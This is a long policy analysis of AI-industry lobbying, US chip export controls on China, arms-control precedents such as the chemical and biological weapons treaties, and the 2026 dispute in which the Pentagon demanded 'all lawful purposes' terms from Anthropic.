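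Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own record for federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The figures in the table come from the companies' filings, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and add up to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the total at $7.5 million because the companies use different accounting methods. Across the industry, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

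The election figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Brussels figures come from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) and Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025).

| Who spent | On what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | $2.15 million |
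| Anthropic | US federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | US federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | $1.53 million |
| Public First | 2026 US midterm elections | more than $63 million |
| Leading the Future | 2026 US midterm elections | at least $54 million |
| 23 largest tech lobbies | EU institutions, per year (2026) | €73 million |
| Whole tech industry | EU institutions, per year (2025) | €151 million |

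Of the two election networks, Leading the Future favours light federal regulation and Public First favours stricter rules. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a group affiliated with Public First, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The networks clashed most visibly over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost.

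In November, voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These figures overstate Leading the Future's relative influence, because it spent on many safe seats. Some of its winners may also not support its positions. It spent more than $2 million on Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

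Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The election figures don't support this, though a cynic could say that Anthropic wants rules that it already meets but its competitors don't. His complaint is stronger when applied to legislation, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one.

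The €73 million figure for Brussels calls for caution because it comes from LobbyControl, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and relies on budgets that companies declare themselves. It also covers only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. Attendance at European Commission workshops is better evidence. The Commission held five workshops on how existing rules worked in practice before it proposed its Digital Omnibus in November 2025, a package that would loosen parts of the EU's AI and data protection laws. Of the 138 attendees, 114 came from companies and 9 from civil society organisations. An open letter called "EU needs AI" claimed to represent European businesses, but Meta employed, financed or had close partnerships with at least a third of its supporters.

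Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported in April 2026 that the EU had copied text from industry proposals into rules that let data centres keep their environmental impact secret. Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) notes that the Commission denied it. Most of this lobbying concerns civilian law, but the same companies, and often the same lobbyists, deal with officials on security matters.

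### A correction: intrusion software

A rule change that a company asked for is more likely to have corrected a mistake than to have been a concession to the company if someone without the company's interest could check its claim, and if officials also heard from people who wanted something different.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should be subject to export controls in each state. In 2013, France and the United Kingdom raised human-rights concerns about surveillance technology, and the group added two kinds of it to the list. The first was equipment for monitoring internet traffic. The second was systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software", along with software for developing such systems. Intrusion software is software designed to escape detection by monitoring tools or to defeat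 a device's protections.

Spyware fits this description, but so does much of what defenders use. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often proves it by writing code that gets past the phone's protections. The researcher then sends the code, or an explanation of it, to the manufacturer, which may be in another country.

Wassenaar's list has no legal force in the United States until the government turns it into a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the Commerce Department's export control office, proposed such a regulation in May 2015 and asked for comments. *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, explains that under the proposal an American would in most cases have needed an export licence to share this sort of know-how with a foreigner.

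Commenters responded with concrete cases. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* describes one type, in which a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's software and the rule prevents an immediate response, during which time attackers could use the flaw. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the wording was vague and too broad, and that it would damage American cyber-defence companies as well as his own research.

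Bratus mentioned his strong ties to industry, and companies that sell security-testing tools also stood to gain from a narrower rule. But the bureau didn't need to trust any of them, because their claim was about how a published text would affect a well-known working practice. Any competent engineer or lawyer could test that claim by reading the text and working through an example.

People with other interests reached similar conclusions. Legislators, companies and internet-freedom groups all called the proposal too broad, according to Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad*. The digital rights group EFF (2015) and its allies told the bureau that they understood both the human-rights concerns behind the controls and the technical details. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, wanted the controls to serve their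 original purpose. It recommended rules based on the developer's intent, who will use a tool and for what, and it asked for another draft and round of comments. Even Garfield (2016), the industry's main witness before Congress, said in *Wassenaar* that his members strongly supported the human-rights aim.

In late July 2015, another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2015), told its clients that Commerce officials were promising a second proposal. But a new US draft could not fix wording that all the Wassenaar member states had agreed on, so the US government decided to renegotiate the text itself. In December 2017, the member states amended it to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, but they kept the controls on tools for commanding and delivering intrusion software.

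The amendment was mostly a correction, because it removed the harm that commenters had described and still covered the original target. But it took four years, during which the United States held off on adopting the 2013 text. Officials could have avoided much of the delay by consulting security researchers before 2013, when the wording would have been easy to change.

### Chips for China

The American controls on AI chips are harder to judge, because much of the argument has been about the future. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later, partly to catch chips that companies such as Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

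#### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in response to public requests for further due-diligence procedures. The rule set out steps to help companies that manufacture, package and test chips comply with the existing controls. In this case, consultation made the controls easier to follow without weakening them.

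The other was the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It put 18 close partners in a top tier with easier access and limited how many chips data centre operators could place in many other countries. It also covered the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* gives the details. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

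Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule burdened industry unnecessarily, strained relations with the countries in the second tier, and "stifled American innovation" (Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*).

Outsiders could check the diplomatic complaint by asking the governments concerned. The claim about innovation was much harder to verify because the main requirements had not yet taken effect. If the tiers were the problem, officials could have redrawn them, but they dropped the whole rule and put nothing comparable in its place for eighteen months.

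Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips during this time, but they could apparently rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The practice began before officials dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, but that was the rule that came closest to limiting it.

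#### The H200 decision

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted to sell directly to China. He argued that AI systems around the world should run on American technology, and that shutting American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. In December 2025, after talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products.

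About five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect. Officials had been refusing such exports by default and would now judge each application separately. The bureau published the change as a final rule, without first seeking outside comments on a draft.

The rule capped sales of a chip to China and Macau at half of its sales to American customers, required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users, and required a third party in the United States to test the chips. The government also collected a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Democrats in Congress called the decision a huge mistake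 that would help China's armed forces and economy.

Later events leave it unclear whether Huang was right. US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data released by a House committee. Beijing then held back many of the H200s, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November. This may be evidence against Huang, since China was steering its companies towards domestic chips whether or not America sold to them. But it could also support him, because China would have had little reason to stop American chips at the border if it did not fear depending on them.

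Huang also said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China, a claim that was easier to check. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers have since found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Nvidia's defenders say that it may have had no verified evidence and cannot follow every chip after a sale. That may be a fair defence, but it means that officials should never have relied on the company's denial.

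The H200 decision looks more like a concession than the Wassenaar amendment does. Huang's main argument was a forecast that nobody could test in advance. He made it partly through personal access to the president, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the approval as a sign of the strong relationship between the two men. Critics spoke mostly in public and after the announcement. Even so, Trump never agreed to the sale of Blackwell chips, and the H200 approval came with real conditions. The wider argument, that restraint only helps a rival, also does not depend on any company's interest.

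#### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the bureau changed direction again, formally ending the diffusion rule and issuing a new one. The new rule required a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also required licences for many advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms.

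The bureau's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. If so, a company may persuade one department without persuading the rest of the government.

Nvidia's board had removed Huang the week before, amid a scandal over his private life that also drew attention to chip smuggling. On 17 November, his interim replacement, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s and other chips of that generation to China, but did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter.

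For now, Washington still permits limited H200 sales under licence, but Nvidia is not making these sales, and the main dispute is now over rented computing power. The new rule took effect on publication and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027, so a company that wants it changed has to argue against a control already in force.

### Checking a company's claims

Officials who read those comments can compare them with what companies have told other audiences. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress told investors the rule would not affect total revenue, because demand for the newest chips exceeds supply. She had a reason to reassure investors, and companies have a reason to alarm regulators.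 But misleading investors can be costly, and if Nvidia now tells the bureau that the rule will be ruinous, it will have to explain why it told investors otherwise. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", which is some evidence that rented chips mattered.

A company's own products can also be evidence against its claims. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that can show which country a chip is operating in, which customers can choose to use. It has nevertheless opposed legislation that would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia can still object that a legal requirement would add costs or put off foreign buyers, but it can hardly say that the checks are impossible. The Chip Security Act, which would require them, has gained support since the scandal, and Congress may add it to the annual defence bill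 in December 2026.

Both questions are harder to answer for military AI. Suppose a developer tells a ministry that a limit on automated target selection would make its system too slow to stop incoming missiles. Evidence from a classified trial might support this, but independent researchers could not see it, and a humanitarian group might not know about the meeting. The ministry could give a few outside engineers clearance to repeat the trial, or ask a competing developer whether its own system has the same problem.

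If neither is possible, the ministry can at least make the exception temporary and record the claim it was based on, so that the developer has to prove its case again when the exception expires. This works for permission to use software, which a ministry can withdraw. It works much less well for exports, because a licensing office cannot recall chips already in a Chinese data centre.

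## How does competition with a rival state change the talks?

When states are rivals, companies can object to almost any proposed limit by saying the other side won't follow it. A company that makes this objection may know a lot about how Chinese models compare with its own, but it usually knows less than the officials it is talking to about what China's armed forces would do without limits.

### Why a one-sided rule looks like a loss

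In a *security dilemma*, a state's effort to make itself safer makes its rival feel less safe, the rival responds, and both may end up worse off, even if neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) applies it to competition over AI. Suppose one state fields software that spots incoming missiles within seconds. Its rival cannot tell from outside whether the same software also picks targets for a first strike, so it speeds up its own programme and drops a rule requiring a human check. The first state then takes this as proof that it was right to hurry.

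Whether a state should accept a limit depends on how sure it is that its rival will keep it. Suppose a state gains 4 if both sides keep the limit and 2 if neither does. It gains 3 if it ignores the limit while its rival complies, and nothing if it alone complies. A state that is certain its rival will comply does better to comply too, by 4 to 3. If it puts the chance at 50%, it expects 2 from complying and 2.5 from ignoring the limit. With these numbers, complying is better only if the state is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will comply. A government that cannot check on its rival can therefore see a rule as one-sided even when both have signed it. If ignoring a limit that the rival keeps were worth 5 instead of 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a state would do better to ignore the limit however sure it was of its rival.

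Promises of restraint have limited power to reassure rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the extreme case in which the United States alone obtains AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. They are unsure this is possible, but they think rivals might fear it anyway. An American promise of restraint would then have to hold after the United States had become far stronger and the people who made the promise had left office.

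Companies can add to the tension between rival states even when they have nothing to do with their government, because a product launch in one country can alarm officials in the other. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

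### Bargaining at two tables

A government that reaches terms with a rival also has to get them accepted at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a *two-level game*. At Level I, negotiators from each government work out a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents, such as legislators, ministries, companies or trade unions, ratify or reject it, with or without a formal vote. For example, Putnam counts ratification as failed if unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. AI companies could similarly obstruct an agreement by going to court to keep foreign inspectors out.

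Putnam calls the set of all agreements that would pass at home a side's *win-set*. Neither side can amend an agreement at home without reopening the negotiation, so the same agreement has to fall inside both win-sets. Larger win-sets therefore make an agreement more likely.

A small win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home, can help a negotiator get better terms. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Rivals know that a government may therefore welcome loud complaints from its industry.

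Putnam also distinguishes two ways a government can break a promise. It may cheat because it benefits from cheating, or it may fail to deliver because it cannot get the terms approved at home, which he calls *involuntary defection*. For example, American negotiators agreed in trade talks to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Consulting industry before signing reduces the risk of involuntary defection because the government learns earlier what it can deliver, but it does nothing about deliberate cheating.

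Foreign pressure can also help people at home who already want a rule. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to extra public spending, and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Each government had a faction that privately favoured what foreign governments were demanding, and Putnam thinks neither the factions nor the pressure would have been enough alone. If a developer or a ministry already wants binding limits on military AI, a rival's demand for the same limits could help it win support for them at home.

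#### A worked example

Suppose a state is negotiating with a rival over inspections of data centres that run military AI. They rate intrusiveness from 0 (no inspections) to 10 (inspectors can open anything at any time). The rival will not accept anything below 5, because it thinks cheating would then go unnoticed. The state's own firms will accept at most 4, because they fear for their trade secrets. No level of inspection is therefore acceptable to both the rival and the firms.

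Officials then ask the firms what they are afraid of. The firms mostly worry that inspectors will copy code and learn customers' names. Officials and engineers write procedures that require inspectors to give notice, work only on the company's own machines and take no files. The firms now accept anything up to 6, so a deal is possible between 5 and 6.

| Situation | Rival's minimum | Firms' maximum | Possible deals |
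|---|---|---|---|
| No special procedures | 5 | 4 | none |
| Procedures protect trade secrets | 5 | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Procedures also hide what the rival needs to see | 7 | 6 | none |

The last row shows the main danger. Protection for trade secrets can also hide cheating, and the rival will ask for more access to make up for it. The firms may also have overstated their objections, and officials who believe the original 4 may give up on a deal that was available.

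### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Two arms control treaties allow a rough test. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Nearly all their ingredients also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, becomes mustard agent in a single step. Inspectors therefore needed access to ordinary commercial plants on a scale no earlier arms treaty had required.

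Part of the American chemical industry made chemical weapons in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. But in 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American capacity, began supporting a ban. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced manufacturers that military work could damage their image. The association's members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. The association also wanted to help shape the treaty before governments finished it, and it knew that opposing a ban would look terrible.

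By the late 1980s the Geneva negotiations on chemical weapons had stalled, partly over how to separate weapons chemicals from industrial ones and how to verify compliance. To break the impasse, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in 1989, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. Companies with about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity sent representatives. They had previously disagreed about inspections, but they jointly pledged to help achieve a global ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Tom Reynolds, who led Australia's industry delegation, called the pledge the first statement the global industry had ever made on anything. Libya and Syria, which other states suspected of having or developing chemical weapons, stayed away.

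After the Canberra conference, an industry forum met regularly in Geneva to advise the diplomats, and its experts helped write the inspection procedures. Under the treaty, plants that make large amounts of the listed chemicals with the widest commercial use get five days' notice of an inspection. Inspectors can come at most twice a year and stay for up to 24 hours. Companies can cover sensitive equipment.

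In 1991 the chemical industry asked for wider inspections than the US government would accept. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The American industry association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of any plant that could make weapons agents, which would spread the burden to their competitors. The US government liked the idea at first, but its negotiators narrowed the proposal after it realised that routine inspectors might enter some of its own sensitive military sites.

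The association also tested the treaty in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House advocacy sheet. The association's president, Fred Webber, told the Senate in April 1997 that the treaty was no threat to American business, and the Senate approved it that month. But opponents, citing government-sponsored trials, warned in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that companies would lose confidential information and that as many as 8,000 might face new reporting duties. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 companies, most of which would fill in a two-page form once a year.

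### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlaws biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Its members had been negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen it since 1995, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Under the draft, states would declare facilities that could serve either peaceful or military purposes, and inspectors could investigate suspected violations and also visit sites where none was suspected. The American drug industry's main association accepted declarations and investigations but opposed the visits, because it thought the risk to proprietary information outweighed their value.

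On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The draft needed the agreement of all 56 participating countries, so one refusal could block it. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, a review by the new Bush administration had found 37 serious problems in the text. Other governments thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision a huge mistake.

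Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. According to *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he also said that the United States had repeatedly set out the positions it needed before it could ratify a protocol. Some countries had ignored them, and he suggested that they might have expected Washington to give way at the end. In Putnam's terms, they overestimated the American win-set. The Panama tactic predictably leads to this mistake, because when all negotiators claim that domestic politics leaves them no room for concessions, their counterparts don't believe even those who are telling the truth.

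### Why the two treaties ended differently

Consultation alone probably doesn't explain why chemical firms supported their treaty. They spent years helping to write it, but drug companies also took part in discussions, and some of that contact backfired. In 1994 the State Department coordinated a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana. It went badly and left companies warier of international inspections.

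Money may also explain the industry's support. The chemical treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, and the White House sheet cites the association's estimate that $500 million to $600 million a year of American companies' trade would be at risk. Webber also warned of lost overseas sales in a letter in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*. The threat to trade probably helps explain why the industry pushed so hard in 1997, but it is a weaker explanation for why the industry had supported a ban since 1978, well before the treaty's terms were settled.

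Biological weapons are also harder to find. A chemical plant needs visible equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials, but Mahley argued that any large biology laboratory could prepare a biological weapon. The difference is one of degree, because ordinary commercial equipment can also make chemical weapons.

The government's own secrets may matter most. The Office of Technology Assessment found that even in the chemical negotiations, protecting national security information was a much greater problem than protecting trade secrets. In 2001 American officials feared that the protocol would expose their biodefence research. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the United States rejected the whole approach of a binding protocol. The Arms Control Association reports that later that year Undersecretary of State John Bolton demanded an end to the negotiations,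 while many close allies wanted to continue. If officials had wanted only to shield drug companies, they could have pressed for narrower visits.

Consultation probably removed an obstacle to the chemical treaty, but better consultation with drug companies would probably not have saved the protocol. Two cases with so many differences cannot settle the matter. In the worked example, procedures raise the firms' limit to 6, but there is still no deal if the defence ministry will accept no more than 3 at its own laboratories. For military AI, the government's limit may be a more common obstacle than the firms' limit.

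### The China argument

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and the leading developers, in submissions quoted by Abiri, used the rivalry with China to argue for the domestic policies they wanted. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state-level AI laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to make sure federal agencies could quickly assess any powerful AI system.

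In these passages the companies do not reject every binding rule. Google asked for a single national framework, which would presumably include binding rules. Politicians were blunter. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that never became law.

The strongest form of the argument against binding rules has three steps: China will reject binding limits or cheat on them, the limits will slow American developers, and a slower America will lose its lead, with consequences for its military as well as its economy. If all three hold, binding rules would make Americans less safe, however sensible each rule looked on its own.

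#### Abiri's reply

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

The policy assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. He points to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from competing models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank there from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Ideas spread through published research, staff who change jobs, and leaks. He thinks export controls on chips have pushed Chinese developers to use their hardware more efficiently.

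It also assumes that rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri replies that good rules can save time. After Congress reformed American drug regulation from 1992 onwards, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months in the most recent period, while approvals rose. Chinese developers face rules too. Baidu had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. Abiri concedes that some rules are bad, and cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

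Finally, the policy assumes that a country is safer if it builds AI first, even without safeguards. Abiri argues that rivals can steal a poorly secured model, strip out its safeguards and use it. This is his reply to people who argue that democracies must build the most powerful AI first so that it reflects their values. If every country drops its rules for fear of falling behind, he argues, all of them face more capable attackers with fewer defences. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

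#### The best answer to Abiri

Abiri's evidence on the American lead is narrower than his conclusion. Two models that score near the maximum on a test will look alike even if one is much better at harder work. A lead of months might also matter a great deal, particularly if AI speeds up AI research and so widens a small lead. Patell and Guest take that possibility seriously, and Abiri allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits.

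His evidence on cost comes mostly from medicines, finance and cars, where predictable rules help honest firms plan. Limits on military use are different because some deliberately slow military action. A rule that an officer must approve each strike delays the strike, and a rival without the rule may shoot first.

The most serious problem is in Abiri's remedy, which is early, verifiable limits shared by several countries. But he writes that monitoring development inside commercial data centres is extraordinarily difficult, far more so than monitoring nuclear weapons. If so, each government would again have to guess whether its rival complies, and with the payoffs above it might reasonably refuse.

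Officials could settle much of the dispute by asking whether a rule would be worth having even if China ignored it. Protecting models from theft and testing them before release for help with biological weapons easily meet this standard, because they protect the country that adopts them. The White House accord of September 2026 covers roughly this kind of rule. Abiri has the stronger argument on such rules, and a company that cites China to oppose one should explain its reasoning to officials. His case is much weaker for limits on autonomous targeting, where much of the military value depends on the other side adopting the same limits.

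### How AI differs from chemicals

The chemical treaty is encouraging because a private industry helped to write binding rules among rivals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which governments developed, whereas private companies lead on AI and may give less weight to the national interest. Chemical firms were also private, but by 1978 they had stopped making the weapons that the treaty would ban, while AI developers are now selling to armed forces. In that respect, AI developers are more like the chemical industry that opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s. They still have as strong an interest as the chemical firms had in helping to write any rules that do come.

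Software is also easy to copy. The chemical weapons treaty relies heavily on quantities. A plant must report the most widely used listed chemicals once it makes 30 tonnes a year, and becomes subject to inspection at 200 tonnes. Governments can also destroy a stockpile while inspectors watch. But a trained model is a file, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that the others are gone. After outsiders leaked Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, developers quickly built many variants of it.

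AI rules are also harder to verify than missile limits. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors distinguished banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked identical from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers have no comparable measurement for what an AI system will do, and that methods for reading a model's internal workings are too immature to convince everyone.

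Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful, because training a leading model takes large, visible and expensive data centres. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the company's work. A procedure like this would raise the firms' limit in the worked example without raising the rival's minimum.

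Counting chips could show a rival that nobody was secretly training a huge new model, but it couldn't show whether a targeting system waits for a human decision. Adapting a finished model for a drone also takes far fewer chips than training it did. Belfield says his proposals would be much less effective if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large data centres less necessary.

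Rivals also have little time to negotiate, because AI models change within months, whereas the chemical weapons negotiations took about two decades. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that formal AI arms control may be premature, and point to *confidence-building measures*, such as sharing information about military AI research, which lower the risk that rivals misread each other. Rivals can agree to these measures more easily because neither has to give up a capability.

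## What happened when the Pentagon and AI companies negotiated limits on military use?

The Pentagon and Anthropic exchanged contract drafts for three months and agreed on almost everything except two uses of Claude. The government then shut Anthropic out of military work and turned to its competitors. Two courts have since disagreed about whether it could lawfully exclude the company.

### The contracts of July 2025

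In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four contracts also provide for the company and the department to share information with each other, so the companies were doing more than selling finished software.

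Anthropic was the first leading developer to put models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers.

The fullest public account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. According to the order, Anthropic had little control over Claude Gov. Automated safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, but on Claude Gov they only record a risk score that Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one, but it always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Once a model was deployed,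 Anthropic could not see what the armed forces asked it to do and had no technical means of enforcing either ban, so the company relied on them to comply.

This arrangement suited both sides for a while. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and it identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

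In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful purposes" clause, which would also cover the department's contractors. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to announced policy.

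Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read together, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person.

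Two incidents made officials suspicious. In one, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is right, a commander in the middle of an attack would have had to phone a supplier, and Michael had good reason to object.

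The other incident concerned an overseas operation. According to RedState, Anthropic placed media reports in the court record that identify it as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. It is unclear whether the concern was moral, legal or technical. Amodei later told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

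By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI abuses by democracies, and gave an interview to the New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's capabilities. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help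 the department move to another supplier.

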